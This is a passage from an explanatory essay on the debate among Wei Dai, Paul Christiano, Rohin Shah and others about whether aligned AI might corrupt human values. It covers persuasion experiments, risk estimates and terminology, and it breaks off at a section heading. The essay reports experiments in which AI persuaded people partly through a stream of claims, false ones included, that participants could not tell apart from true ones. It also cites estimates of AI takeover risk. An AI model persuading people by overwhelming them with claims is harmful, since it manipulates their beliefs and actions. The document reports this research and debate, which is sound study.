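Experiments on persuasion come closer to Dai's concern, because they use arguments and change what people say they believe. The 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against champion debaters are the most demanding so far, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

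In the first two experiments, AI working at full speed shifted opinion by 13.9 points on average. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of the 318 humans was. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in the same position. As a group, the debaters improved by only about one point after this coaching, which could easily have been chance.

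#### Whether people noticed false claims

The study's findings on accuracy bear most directly on Shah's objection. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the AI at full speed and about 12 from the slowed version. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

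If explicit reasoning reliably warned people that something was wrong, the effect should have appeared in this experiment. In fairness to Shah, it is hard to think carefully while receiving a stream of 300-word messages. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back. The participants were somewhat like people who see a picture for a fifteenth of a second, and the experiment can't show how they would have done with hours to think and sources to consult.

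#### A change of opinion or a change of values

A shift of 13.9 points in opinion on a policy does not by itself show that people's values were corrupted. Someone who wants fewer people to sleep on the street may change her mind about a housing policy because she has learned a fact about it, while her goal stays the same. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so part of the shift may have been an improvement. To find corruption, the researchers would have had to show that people would reject the change after careful reflection, which they did not set out to test.

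The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume, which looks like ordinary persuasion, only more of it. The AI did not succeed by finding the sort of strange input that fools an image classifier. This fits Christiano's modest reading, that people have weaknesses everyone already knew about, at least as well as it fits Dai's island. But these experiments did not include a search for whatever worked best on each listener, which is what Dai feared. The 2025 study in which a second model chose among draft replies did include a simple search of this kind, and the gains were modest.

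The effect extended to people's behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

#### Months later

Most of the change did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers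 had any detectable effect on what they gave.

This counts against the idea that one conversation with a persuasive AI does lasting damage to most people's views. It is less clear whether it counts in favour of human reasoning, because the follow-up can't show whether people thought the arguments over and rejected them, which would support Shah, or simply forgot them. The participants also mostly had a few conversations with strangers in a paid study, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would build up in someone who talked to the same AI every day.

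Fading also doesn't undo what people did while they were persuaded. The charity kept the money from the first round. The woman in the earlier example might well lose interest in the argument about her brother by the following spring, but her new will would stand unless she changed it back.

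## Why intent-alignment researchers ranked the problem lower

In November 2018 Christiano agreed that a well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values, and called this a real problem. Shah was less sure, but both thought it more urgent to get AI systems to try to do what people want. They gave most of their reasons in a long discussion with Dai under *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which Christiano had published that April and LessWrong republished in November.

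### An aligned AI can be wrong

Christiano's definition counts an assistant as aligned even if it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, as long as it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano chose what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading of "she is trying to do what he wants", in which she is trying to do whatever he wants but may be mistaken about what that is. In the *de re* reading, he wants one particular thing, oranges, and she is trying to get it.

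Christiano thought it was defensible to define alignment more broadly, so that it included fixing an AI's moral and psychological mistakes. He liked that definition less because it would include many problems that he considered "much less urgent" and that probably needed quite different techniques.

An aligned AI can also ask its user the wrong questions. Before asking whether the user prefers apples or oranges, it weighs how much the choice matters, how sure it already is of the answer, and how annoying the question would be. It is still aligned if it misjudges these. The same is true of the AI whose demonstration of a grief-removing implant changes what a woman wants.

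Shah described Christiano's approach as a split between motivation (whether the AI is trying to do what people want) and competence (whether it succeeds). He preferred this to another common plan, defining good behaviour and then building a machine to produce it, because that plan fails if either step goes wrong. He thought motivation contained the main urgent difficulty, because a well-motivated AI's mistakes were much less likely to cause human extinction, unless one of those mistakes was building a badly motivated successor.

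Dai found the split useful but complained that it made some urgent problems look secondary. Helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems would both count as matters of competence.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and do nothing drastic and irreversible in the meantime. Dai agreed that this was easy to realise, but thought helping was much harder. He also thought an AI needs to know something about values before it can tell which actions are irreversible in a way that matters. For example, a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might think everyone should be working to stop humanity from spreading into space, where it could create suffering on a vast scale. To them, spending the day on anything else could be a drastic and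 irreversible mistake. An AI that is only slightly unsure about values can avoid whatever looks irreversible on any plausible view, but this may rule out nearly everything if the AI is very unsure.

Shah said he meant something closer to continuing the status quo, which an AI can recognise without settling any moral question. That gives the AI a workable default, but not a neutral one, because the negative utilitarian fears things carrying on as usual.

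Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, because defending against it probably takes great competence and an AI under attack can't take its time to improve. He had first called this a more distant problem, but withdrew that reason when Dai questioned it. He was willing to use the split without implying that only motivation was urgent, though he suspected it was too late to separate the two ideas.

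### Who used the word first

Dai also thought that Christiano had given "alignment" a narrow meaning when it already had a broad one. He pointed to an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, that he believed someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had written. It defined AI alignment as the whole field of research into building advanced AI that has good results. MIRI had earlier used "Friendliness" for a problem that included working out what people value, as in CEV, and had then switched to "alignment" as though the two words meant the same thing.

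Christiano remembered the history differently. He had called his subject "AI control", following Bostrom, until Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "AI alignment" in a 2017 email discussion. Bensinger wanted a name for the problem of getting an AI to act for the people it is supposed to serve. Christiano said that none of Bensinger's proposed definitions included defending people's values against other AI systems. He also thought that MIRI's first published use of the word, for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, was much the same as his own. Dai disagreed. He argued that a user who misunderstands his own values may want something harmful, and that an AI trying to provide it is not pursuing a beneficial goal.

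Christiano's other objection was that the broad definition covers too much. An AI that predicts the world more accurately will tend to produce better results, so work on prediction might count as alignment. The definition would also include problems that people would face without AI. Dai proposed including a problem only if AI made it much worse or if the design of AI systems offered a good way to solve it.

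Dai, following a suggestion by Shah, proposed keeping "alignment" for the broad field and calling the narrow problem "AI motivation". Christiano thought "AI motivation" sounded too much like human psychology. He thought "alignment" should refer to the narrow problem, since most people already used it that way, and suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad field. Dai thought this was the best choice if everyone could agree to switch.

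Dai worried that someone who knew only the broad meaning of "alignment" might hear a speaker express cautious optimism about Christiano's alignment work and conclude that the whole problem, including the part about human values, was easier than the speaker believed.

Christiano conceded that it is "bad to use a definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research by implication, and that he should not have given urgency as a reason for his definition. He still thought motivation was the most urgent part and was comfortable saying so openly. He planned to soften the post, but decided its wording was basically what he had meant and left in the phrase "much less urgent".

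Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding about the word "want". Dai had taken it to mean what people currently think they want. Christiano meant an idealised version that he could not yet define precisely, so he treated "what H wants" and "what H truly values" as the same. Dai said this explained a big part of the difference he had seen between their definitions. On Christiano's reading, an aligned AI is trying to serve values that its user may not yet have worked out. This brings the two men closer on what the AI should aim for, but an AI with the right aim could still corrupt those values by accident.

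### How large is the risk?

Christiano said he had no simple argument for putting alignment first and that his reasons were entirely quantitative. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI would be clearly superhuman within 20 subjective years, and in those cases he expected misalignment to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. If the chance is taken as one in three, the expected loss is about 6.7 per cent, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year over the 20 years. He also thought misalignment was reasonably tractable, and guessed that trying to influence how society's values change was about ten times less cost-effective than working on alignment.

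Dai thought the risk of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as large as the risk from badly motivated AI. He put each above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within those 20 subjective years. With existential catastrophe defined as the loss of nearly all of the future's value, the two men gave similar estimates for misalignment and disagreed mainly about corruption. Dai wasn't sure how to argue the point, because they had discussed it before without getting close to agreement.

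Dai later took Christiano to mean that value corruption would reduce the future's value by only about 2 per cent, a tenth of the figure for misalignment. Christiano explained that he had been comparing how much a given amount of work could achieve, not how much was at stake. He could therefore consider corruption a large risk and still rank it low if he thought people could do little about it.

Dai and Christiano disagreed less about staffing. Dai estimated that about 20 researchers were working full time, mostly on AI motivation, and that nobody was working on value corruption. His rule of thumb was that staffing should be roughly proportional to risk, so even if Christiano was right that corruption was only a tenth as important, at least two people should be working on it. Christiano thought this was roughly right, although he would give easier problems two to ten times more resources per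 unit of risk. He was happy to recommend about ten people on motivation for each person on value drift, and said he would gladly fund work on drift.

Christiano added that an extra person might do more good on the less urgent problem if it was neglected enough. For example, suppose motivation is ten times as important as value corruption, and the benefit of one more researcher equals a problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. With 20 people on motivation, another adds 10/20, or half a unit. With one person on value corruption, another adds a whole unit. A new researcher would do more good on value corruption until it has two people, which was Dai's number.

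By the same rule, Dai's estimates would imply that equal numbers of people should work on each problem, but he did not ask for that. He saw no reason for Christiano to change fields and only wanted him not to discourage others from forming their own view. Christiano agreed that he should be more careful.

### Christiano's version of the case for worry

Christiano thought that anyone who believed the risk was so large should be able to say why. He wrote out one possible argument himself.

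1. People's values are very sensitive to changes in their surroundings. They have also changed throughout history, so the argument has to explain why this is a problem now. Perhaps the earlier changes were bad too, or perhaps values can withstand the kinds of change that occur in nature but not new kinds.
2. The changes within one generation could be enough to halve the value of the future.
3. There is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that AI will speed up these changes far more than it speeds up research on how to prevent them.
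4. Understanding how to prevent drift would make a real difference to how much of it happens.
5. People might go through several generations' worth of change before new research made their original understanding obsolete, so it matters how much they know when they first build such AI.
6. People may not understand drift well at present, and research could greatly improve their understanding.

Christiano pointed out that an argument like this needs many claims to be true. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a change that halves the future's value, the expected loss is 25 per cent, about as large as Dai feared. But if three more claims must also hold, each with an even chance of being true, the expected loss that research could prevent is only about 3 per cent. Christiano did not multiply the steps himself, and the even chances are invented, but the example shows how two people could accept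 the same outline and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

Christiano thought that, provided AI was aligned, people already had a reasonable idea of how to protect someone who cared about drift. That person could reflect in isolation from whatever was driving economic and military competition. In the most extreme version, they would live in a sealed environment, or wait in cold storage, while an AI looked after their resources. They would grow and reflect at their own pace and take control when they were ready. Dai had given reasons why this might not be fully satisfactory, but Christiano did not think they were likely enough to change his assessment.

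His other doubt was that most people don't care about drift and aren't inclined to think about how their preferences change. Even if researchers found a way to prevent it, few people might want to use it. Someone could try to change people's attitudes instead, but would be competing with many other influences on them.

Dai concluded instead that if people don't care strongly how their values change, the designers of AI systems have more influence over the result, so it is more valuable for designers to know how to use that influence well. People who care a little might accept protection from manipulation if it required little sacrifice, and research could reduce the sacrifice required. Dai also thought someone like him could persuade a small number of designers much more easily than all of their future users.

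Christiano partly agreed. He thought it was reasonable to study what drives changes in values and to seek influence over changes that most people ignore, but warned that some efforts to gain influence would be zero-sum. He still thought that indifference made research less worthwhile, all else being equal.

Another participant saw a danger in letting designers steer people's values. It might be good for the values of people living in a world run by AI to develop, but the values of whoever controls the AI should stay fixed, because otherwise there would be no standard for judging the changes. The same people would therefore find it hard both to live in that world and to control the AI.

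### What would it mean to get values wrong?

Christiano usually described the problem by saying that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how. Dai objected that this implicitly assumes there are no moral facts to discover. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, and their preferred methods are guesses about how to get there. They would not normally say that they have preferences about how their mathematical beliefs develop. If morality is similar, asking people how they would like to change would not be enough, and an AI may need to help them find out what is actually good. That could mean solving hard philosophical problems.

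Dai thought Christiano's description also made failure sound less serious. If people have true values and build a future that ignores them, they may lose almost everything worth having. But if they only have preferences about how their values develop, a future shaped by the wrong values at least satisfies the values they ended up with.

Christiano did not see why the problem would be easier without moral facts. He could be wrong about what he wanted his robot to do, because the right action might depend on things he didn't know, and he could be wrong about how he wanted his values to develop in the same way. If anything, he thought moral facts would make the problem slightly easier, because there would be something fixed to correct mistakes against, as in mathematics.

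Dai gave an example in which he thought the difference mattered. A user tells an AI that he wants to discover his true values by a certain method and asks for help. If there are no moral facts, Dai argued, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to use the method. If there are, it can also check whether the method leads to the truth, and warn him or refuse to help if it doesn't.

Christiano answered by separating what is good, what the user would want in some idealised sense, and what the user wants now. An AI that considered only current wants would miss the faulty method, whether or not moral facts exist. One that considered idealised wants would catch it, because the user would presumably reject a method that locked him into a mistake. Christiano therefore thought the choice between realism and its alternatives made little difference to how to build the AI.

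This answers Dai's example if idealisation is well defined. If two reasonable ways of idealising the same user lead to different values, an AI seeking moral facts can still investigate which is correct, while an AI seeking the user's idealised wants must first choose a method of idealisation. Dai's remaining point was that nobody knows which account of morality is right, and that a fair description of the problem should include finding out which is.

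They also differed over the word "corruption". Christiano avoided it because it suggests a sharp line between good and bad changes, and because listeners tended to think the speaker wanted values never to change. Dai had not considered this and thought it was a good point. He noted that "drift" has the same disadvantage and asked for suggestions for a better word.

### Trainers and users

In December, Christiano distinguished between the people who train an AI and the people who use it, which gave him another reason to keep human safety problems partly separate from alignment.

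| | People who train the AI | People who use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | They show the AI how to reason in a corrigible way, because nobody can yet write this down explicitly | They are the people whose wishes the AI tries to serve |
| Can someone else do the job? | Yes, and a sufficiently good theory of such reasoning could replace them altogether | No, because what the AI is looking for is indirectly encoded in the users |
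| Does intent alignment require a solution to their safety problems? | Yes | No |
| Remedy | Better training, and methods that still work when a person fails | Better understanding, tools, institutions and leadership |

Christiano had designed security amplification to contain errors by trainers. He did not expect training to remove most human weaknesses, so the method had to tolerate them. But if the AI faithfully helps a user whose values are already going wrong, it is still aligned by his definition, and the harm is a separate problem.

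Dai asked how this fit with Christiano's earlier argument that corrigible AI tends to improve. In that argument, a single overseer trained the AI, corrected it and supplied the preferences it served. If the trainers and users are different people, the AI might become faithful to the wrong group.

Christiano explained that the overseer trains a system to answer questions for whoever asks them. To build an assistant for a customer, Alice, the overseer has the system answer questions about what the assistant should do next to be corrigible to her. Nobody replaces the overseer with Alice after training, because the training was for serving customers like her from the start. The assistant will serve Alice imperfectly if the company that trains it has imperfect motives, as with other technology today.

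Dai thought "corrigible" was the wrong word for this kind of assistant. It will refuse if Alice asks how to break into a bank or asks for its source code, and it won't let her modify it or shut it down. He suggested that it was instead "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies". So a company's policies, as well as the user's wishes, would affect how the AI treated the user's values.

Christiano listed several ways to reduce the danger for users. Researchers could learn more about how to deliberate well and which pressures corrupt people's values. They could build AI that is better at helping people work out what they really want. Developers of potentially manipulative technology could choose safer defaults, which he thought might make a huge difference to people who weren't thinking about how their choices would change them. People could also give more influence to the very wise.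 He expected AI systems eventually to do far more of this work than humans, but thought much damage could happen first.

Christiano believed some of his own research might help too. In November, he had mentioned factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small ones, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both might make AI relatively better at philosophy. Dai agreed that this was reasonable, but thought other researchers might have different ideas, and that some versions of these methods would help with values more than others.

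### Can people agree to be careful?

Shah thought the remedy lay mostly outside AI design. He agreed that metaphilosophy was hard and that humanity would eventually have to solve it. If the people running AI systems shared that view, he thought, a well-motivated AI would probably be enough. People who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time, and the AI could suggest arguments they had missed. If they did not share it, he was very pessimistic, because an AI that learned its goals from them would probably learn that there was nothing to solve.

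He therefore saw this as mainly a problem of social coordination. He wanted more public writing about what humanity should do after it builds advanced AI, including the option of deliberating for a long time before using the resources of space. Other possibilities were persuading everyone to be cautious, or one group gaining a large enough lead to enforce caution on everyone else.

Shah also made a general argument against technical solutions. Suppose an AI prevents its operator from using some corrupting technology. If the operator would want this on reflection, a well-motivated AI will do it anyway, so no separate solution is needed. If the operator would not want it even on reflection, it is hard to see where the AI would get the idea, or why the operator would choose to run such an AI.

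Dai replied with examples of what researchers could do. They could make AI at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, for instance by having it imitate philosophers or infer the goals behind their reasoning. A user could then ask whether a technology was likely to corrupt him, or whether a persuasive moral argument was sound. Researchers might also solve metaethics, the question of what moral claims are about, and build the answer into the AI. Then, even if its user became corrupt, the AI would still have the right goal and might later undo the damage.

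Shah's argument does not apply to the first of these examples. Most people would be glad to have an AI that could recognise a bad moral argument, but a good motive does not give an AI that ability. The argument applies more strongly to the second example, because a user who does not already accept the built-in answer has little reason to run the AI.

Dai replied more generally that Shah's optimism proved too much, because it would also imply that alignment research is not urgent. If people can cooperate well enough to hold back corrupting technology, perhaps they can also delay AI until they solve alignment.

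Shah saw two differences. AI development was already under way, but advanced AI had no established uses yet that a new rule would have to overturn. He also thought people find it easier to restrict their future selves, especially if they are about to gain something else. For example, a society might readily postpone settling space if automation was about to give everyone a life of leisure.

Dai pointed out that AI development had once been new as well, and asked whether it would have made sense then to neglect alignment because people would probably agree not to build AI. He asked Shah to name a realistic agreement that would prevent both accidental corruption and deliberate manipulation. He argued that even if the solution was social, someone had to work on technical solutions first, because policymakers were unlikely to accept very burdensome restrictions until researchers had tried hard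 to find an alternative and failed.

Shah said he had found his reasons by looking for arguments to support an intuition, and that half an hour of conversation might well overturn them. He also thought that he and Dai disagreed less than it appeared, because he had been talking about how to get AI to do what people want, while Dai had been talking about how to make the future go well. He said that if he became much more pessimistic about coordination, he would put more effort into strategy and governance, or at least advise other people to.

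### Later estimates

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2021 essay that described intent alignment as one step towards a larger goal. He wanted to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition for money, power and influence. Aligned AI systems could compete on people's behalf while the people took their time. This expanded on the protection he had described in 2018, but he was now less confident that it would be enough. People need to hear one another's arguments to reflect well, but these conversations also let them manipulate one another. He did not think intent alignment addressed this problem, and was not sure anything did cleanly. He said Dai's comments and his conversations with Dai had largely inspired this part of the essay.

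Christiano considered letting people split up and deliberate separately for a long time. The difficulty would come when they met again, because some might by then have decided to treat the others as opponents.

In the comments, Dai suggested that deliberation might have worked as well as it had only because of competition. Good habits of reasoning had spread partly through conquest and partly because societies adopted them to keep up with rivals. Without that pressure, he thought, such habits might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, because beliefs, like clothes, show which group a person belongs to. Christiano had raised a similar worry in the essay. A community that reasons badly normally loses influence to others, but it might keep its share forever in a world where AI protects everyone's resources.

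Dai thought people would lose easily more than half of the future's potential by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10 per cent through mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 per cent through harder ones. Among the avoidable ones, he thought the main danger was that people would use AI to lock in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. He saw little evidence that societies often get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai admitted that direct evidence about permanence would be hard to find, but he knew people who had become certain of false political claims, and he could not change their minds. He asked why Christiano expected nearly everyone to recover.

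In December 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked Christiano about dangers from AI other than misalignment. Christiano said he was most scared that humanity would go wrong in working out what it wants. He compared this to alignment because people would get few chances to try again. A society that had taken a bad path would be "by construction now happy" with where it was, and nobody outside it would point out the mistake. If a world with AI and a world without it reached different views about what is good, he said, he would not know which to trust.

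Christiano gave new estimates in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows as diagrams. He thought there was a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI: 22 per cent from an AI takeover, 9 per cent from most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent from other disasters during a period of very fast change. These included people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

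| Year | Writer | AI does not do what people want | People's values or deliberation go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Christiano | About 20 per cent of the future's value, if superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years | No total, but work on it about ten times less cost-effective |
| 2018 | Dai | Risk above 20 per cent, on the same condition | Risk above 20 per cent, on the same condition |
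| 2021 | Christiano | 10 to 20 per cent of the future's value | About 20 per cent of the future's value |
| 2021 | Dai | No figure in this exchange | More than 50 per cent of the future's value |
| 2023 | Christiano | 22 per cent chance of a takeover | 15 per cent chance, including some other disasters |

The figures measure different things, and Christiano warned that his 2023 numbers changed from day to day. But in both 2021 and 2023, he gave the two kinds of failure roughly similar weight. It is unclear whether he changed his mind about the size of the problem, because in 2018 he compared only the value of working on each. Dai's 2021 estimate is higher than his 2018 minimum, but it also covers mistakes that people might make without help from AI.

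One reader of the 2023 estimates noticed that the risk of people "going crazy" was comparable to that of a takeover, and that far fewer people were working on it. The reader thought this might be a great opportunity if anyone could find a practical way to reduce the risk. Another reader replied that the risk was probably much harder to influence because it would come later, after people had already had help from a huge amount of superhuman AI labour.

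## 2019 to 2026: how the idea spread, and under what names

Within weeks of Dai's two posts, Richard Ngo, a self-described newcomer to AI safety, included Dai's idea in a general survey of the field, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). Ngo had just been to a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The people he met there gave very different reasons for worrying about AGI. He sorted their reasons into six arguments and thought someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

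### A separate argument for AI safety

| Ngo's name for the argument | Why AI is dangerous or important |
|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal very hard will seize control and leave little that people value |
| The target loading problem | Even designers who know exactly what they want don't know how to make an AI try to do it |
| The prosaic alignment problem | AI built with present methods comes to dominate the economy, and people lose the ability to correct it |
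| The human safety problem | No human would produce a good long-term future if given absolute power |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use obedient AI to invent terrible weapons, manipulate politics or run huge projects carelessly |
| Large impacts | AGI will change the world so much that it is worth learning how to steer the change |

Ngo put more weight on power and time than Dai, who had concentrated on the situations in which people judge badly. If nobody is safe with absolute power, Ngo wrote, it is not enough to build an AI that identifies and carries out the values of even a very altruistic person. He mentioned that power corrupts and that people use morality to impress one another, but he thought a subtler version of the argument was stronger. It makes sense to treat people as mostly rational in everyday life, but not when they face extremely addictive experiences or strange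 moral dilemmas, which suggests that their values are somewhat incoherent. Ngo expected that if his own brain ran for a billion years, his values would change in ways he would now reject. Yet a good future requires some person, or a succession of people, to keep acceptable values for at least about that long.

A small risk in each generation can become a large one over thousands of years. Suppose each generation has a 1 per cent chance of adopting terrible values that no later generation abandons. A society would then have only about a 1.8 per cent chance of avoiding this for 400 generations, or roughly 10,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 3,800 per generation. The numbers are only illustrative, and the outlook is much better if societies usually recover from bad values.

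Ngo considered giving power to a group instead of one person. He thought a small committee would be less erratic, but a larger one would have the familiar problems of democracy. He knew of no institution likely to last safely for thousands of years. Alex Zhu had suggested to him that a person and a civilisation face much the same problem, since both consist of parts with different goals. Ngo also thought AGI might reduce the drift in people's values as well as amplify it, and that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable.

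In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Dai objected to how Ngo had separated the human safety problem from misuse. If an AI with a good goal destroyed the world by accident, researchers would call it a failure of AI safety. Dai wanted to call the same accident a failure of human safety if people caused it, but Ngo had put it under misuse and vulnerabilities.

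Another reader said the difference was between some people being careless or malevolent in the everyday sense and the possibility that everyone would be, given enough power and a weird enough situation. Ngo agreed, and imagined a few unusually wise and kind people ruling the world with an AGI that obeyed practical commands but couldn't help them with ethics. Misuse would no longer be a danger, but the rulers' values might still go wrong in the long run.

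Dai accepted the distinction but still wanted "human safety problems" to cover both, just as "AI safety problems" covers short-term and long-term dangers. He had written mostly about the long term because other people already recognised the short-term problems. Ngo told Dai that Dai's ideas were the main inspiration for the argument, though not the only one.

This is clear evidence of influence, but Ngo later dropped the argument. He added a note saying he no longer really thought of it as an AI safety problem, but gave no reason. By then he saw most of the other arguments as parts of a single argument that humans may lose control of the future once they are only the second most intelligent species.

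### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai noticed that Ngo's list left out an argument he had been making for years. In February 2019 he reposted his comment about it as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). He argued that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He could think of five ways this might happen. He had described three of them in 2013: programming in the answers, programming in philosophical reasoning itself, or relying on human philosophers, real or simulated. Other people had since proposed the other two, which made him slightly more optimistic.

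- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before humanity settles space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on the questions.
- AI systems are corrigible to their users. Some users care about philosophy, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure their share of the universe until they have the answers.

He said he wrote about human safety problems partly in response to the proposal about corrigible AI, to show how hard it would be to keep those users safe. In this argument, human safety problems are one of several obstacles, along with competition and the difficulty of getting everyone to agree.

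One commenter thought Dai's argument showed a failure of imagination, because it relied on the few solutions he could think of. Dai replied that if people work on a problem for a long time and every approach looks difficult, this is some evidence the problem is hard. The commenter agreed but gave a counterexample from physics. Soviet physicists rejected a family of theories for years because of a mathematical inconsistency, and one of those theories later became the most precise in physics, although the inconsistency remains. The commenter suggested that AI alignment might also make adequate progress without settling its philosophical foundations.

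Another commenter asked whether a merely good future required so much philosophy. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance people would get lucky and need much less, but didn't want to rely on that. The commenter concluded that more work on philosophy was worthwhile because so much value was at stake, but wasn't convinced that a fairly good future required it.

#### Can the philosophy wait?

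Shah had planned to tell his newsletter's readers that he expected the approach based on corrigible AI to "just work". Dai replied that nobody had sketched a plausible way to prevent accidental or deliberate value corruption without doing hard philosophy. Shah thought people who cared about philosophy would also think about value drift and ask their AI to be careful.

Dai and Shah disagreed about which people would need to be careful. Dai expected competing companies to sell AI that did what customers wanted, so the caution of a company's own supervisors would not protect its customers. Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with the supervisors, and that governments would stop customers from seriously harming everyone else. He again accepted that this much power might corrupt the supervisors.

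Shah also doubted that people needed to solve any of this before they had powerful AI. He argued that a person and a corrigible AI could develop a theory of value corruption together, and that the AI could hold back any question that might corrupt the person until the theory was ready. Dai answered that developing such a theory is itself philosophy. If people had made little progress in understanding philosophical reasoning by then, he said, AI might not be able to help much, and people would probably never reverse any corruption that had happened in the meantime.

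So a lot depended on whether AI would be worse at philosophy than at technology. Shah expected AI systems to have roughly human strengths and weaknesses, because developers seemed to be producing them by a process like the one that produced people. They also had plenty of philosophical writing to learn from. He thought AI might have more room to improve on people in philosophy than in technology, because people are barely capable of philosophy.

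Dai pointed out that there was even more scientific writing, and scientists can use experiments to find their mistakes. Developers could therefore push AI much harder towards technological progress without it going astray. Customers would also pay more for technical skill. Nobody understands why people developed philosophical ability, so AI might acquire it in the same unexplained way. Dai thought it would be risky to count on this. Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position. Dai added that even if an AI seemed good at philosophy, people who did not understand philosophical reasoning could not tell whether it was helping them or leading them astray.

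Shah remained optimistic but took the claim out of his newsletter because he had no good argument for it. He had considered a historical argument that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than new technology had damaged people's judgement. But he noted that if past generations' values had been corrupted, people today would not recognize it as corruption.

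A few years later another critic applied Shah's optimism to language models. He asked why AI would not learn to do philosophy by default, from existing philosophical writing and people's ratings of its answers. If it stayed bad at philosophy, people would notice and not give it power, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. People might reward philosophy that only looked good, but they might do the same with economic policy, so he thought researchers should work on the general problem of training AI to be honest and competent. Dai answered that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies, but may not recover if their members permanently fix their present values, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or an ideology. This is a reason to worry more about philosophical mistakes, but it doesn't show that they need a separate technical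 solution.

### One entry among many

In 2019 Dai also drew up *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list of everything that might have to go right to avoid disaster. He included several human failures alongside technical ones such as coding errors. For example, people in control of AI might cause vast suffering before they are morally mature, or permanently lock in a mistaken idea of what is good. They might also end up with the wrong values because of too little "metaphilosophical paternalism", by which he seems to mean that their AI does too little to protect them from their own bad philosophical reasoning.

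Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, offered to maintain the list and became its co-author. One danger added later, in October 2020, was that persuasive AI might badly damage a society's ability to work out what is true. The list made these dangers easy to find and discuss one at a time, but readers could take up any one of them without accepting, or even hearing about, Dai's claim that people judge well only in a small range of situations.

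### When people compete to be good

Dai's most popular statement of his worry, *Morality is Scary* (December 2021), doesn't depend on strange situations. In it, he complained that many alignment researchers imagine that everyone is like a moral philosopher who suspects he is confused about morality and wants to reason his way to something better. Dai thought only a small fraction of people are like this.

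His alternative came from the journalist Will Storr's book *The Status Game*. Storr argues that people gain status by displaying virtue, and that each group has its own rules about what counts as virtue. This often has good effects, such as billionaires paying for libraries. But the rules vary enormously, and they feel like facts to the people who follow them. Storr's examples include societies where sleeping facing west is taboo, and others that approve of practices most people today consider abuse.

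Dai later described how this competition can push a value to extremes. A group happens to treat some quality as the mark of a good person. People try to show a little more of it than others, and as the normal amount rises, they have to show still more. In his example from Chinese history, devotion to parents became so competitive that people treated someone as a model for cutting off a piece of his own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

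As an invented example, suppose everyone in a village would privately be happy to give 20 hours a year to religious observance. Each year, everyone does 5 per cent more than last year's average to avoid looking lazy. After 30 years they are giving about 86 hours, although nobody ever wanted to. In practice, such displays stop growing when they become too burdensome, but AI might raise or remove that limit by making them easier.

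In 2018 Dai had worried mainly that AI would take people outside the conditions in which their judgement works. If Storr is right, people's moral judgement is unreliable even in ordinary conditions, and an aligned AI may help them compete. Dai gave the example of someone who asks an AI to make him more moral but partly wants fewer doubts about his existing beliefs. An AI that gave him what he wanted would remove his best chance of correcting them. Dai wrote that part of him was more scared of many futures in which "alignment is solved" than of one where an AI wiped out all life.

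The evidence in the post is mostly anecdotal. Storr reports, for instance, that only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous, but donors can have reasons other than status for letting a recipient know who they are. A critic of Dai's writing on status later said that LessWrong users never define the word clearly and can use it to explain anything. The post's examples show that groups can sincerely hold very different moral views, but not how much status competition contributed to those views.

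#### Private utopias

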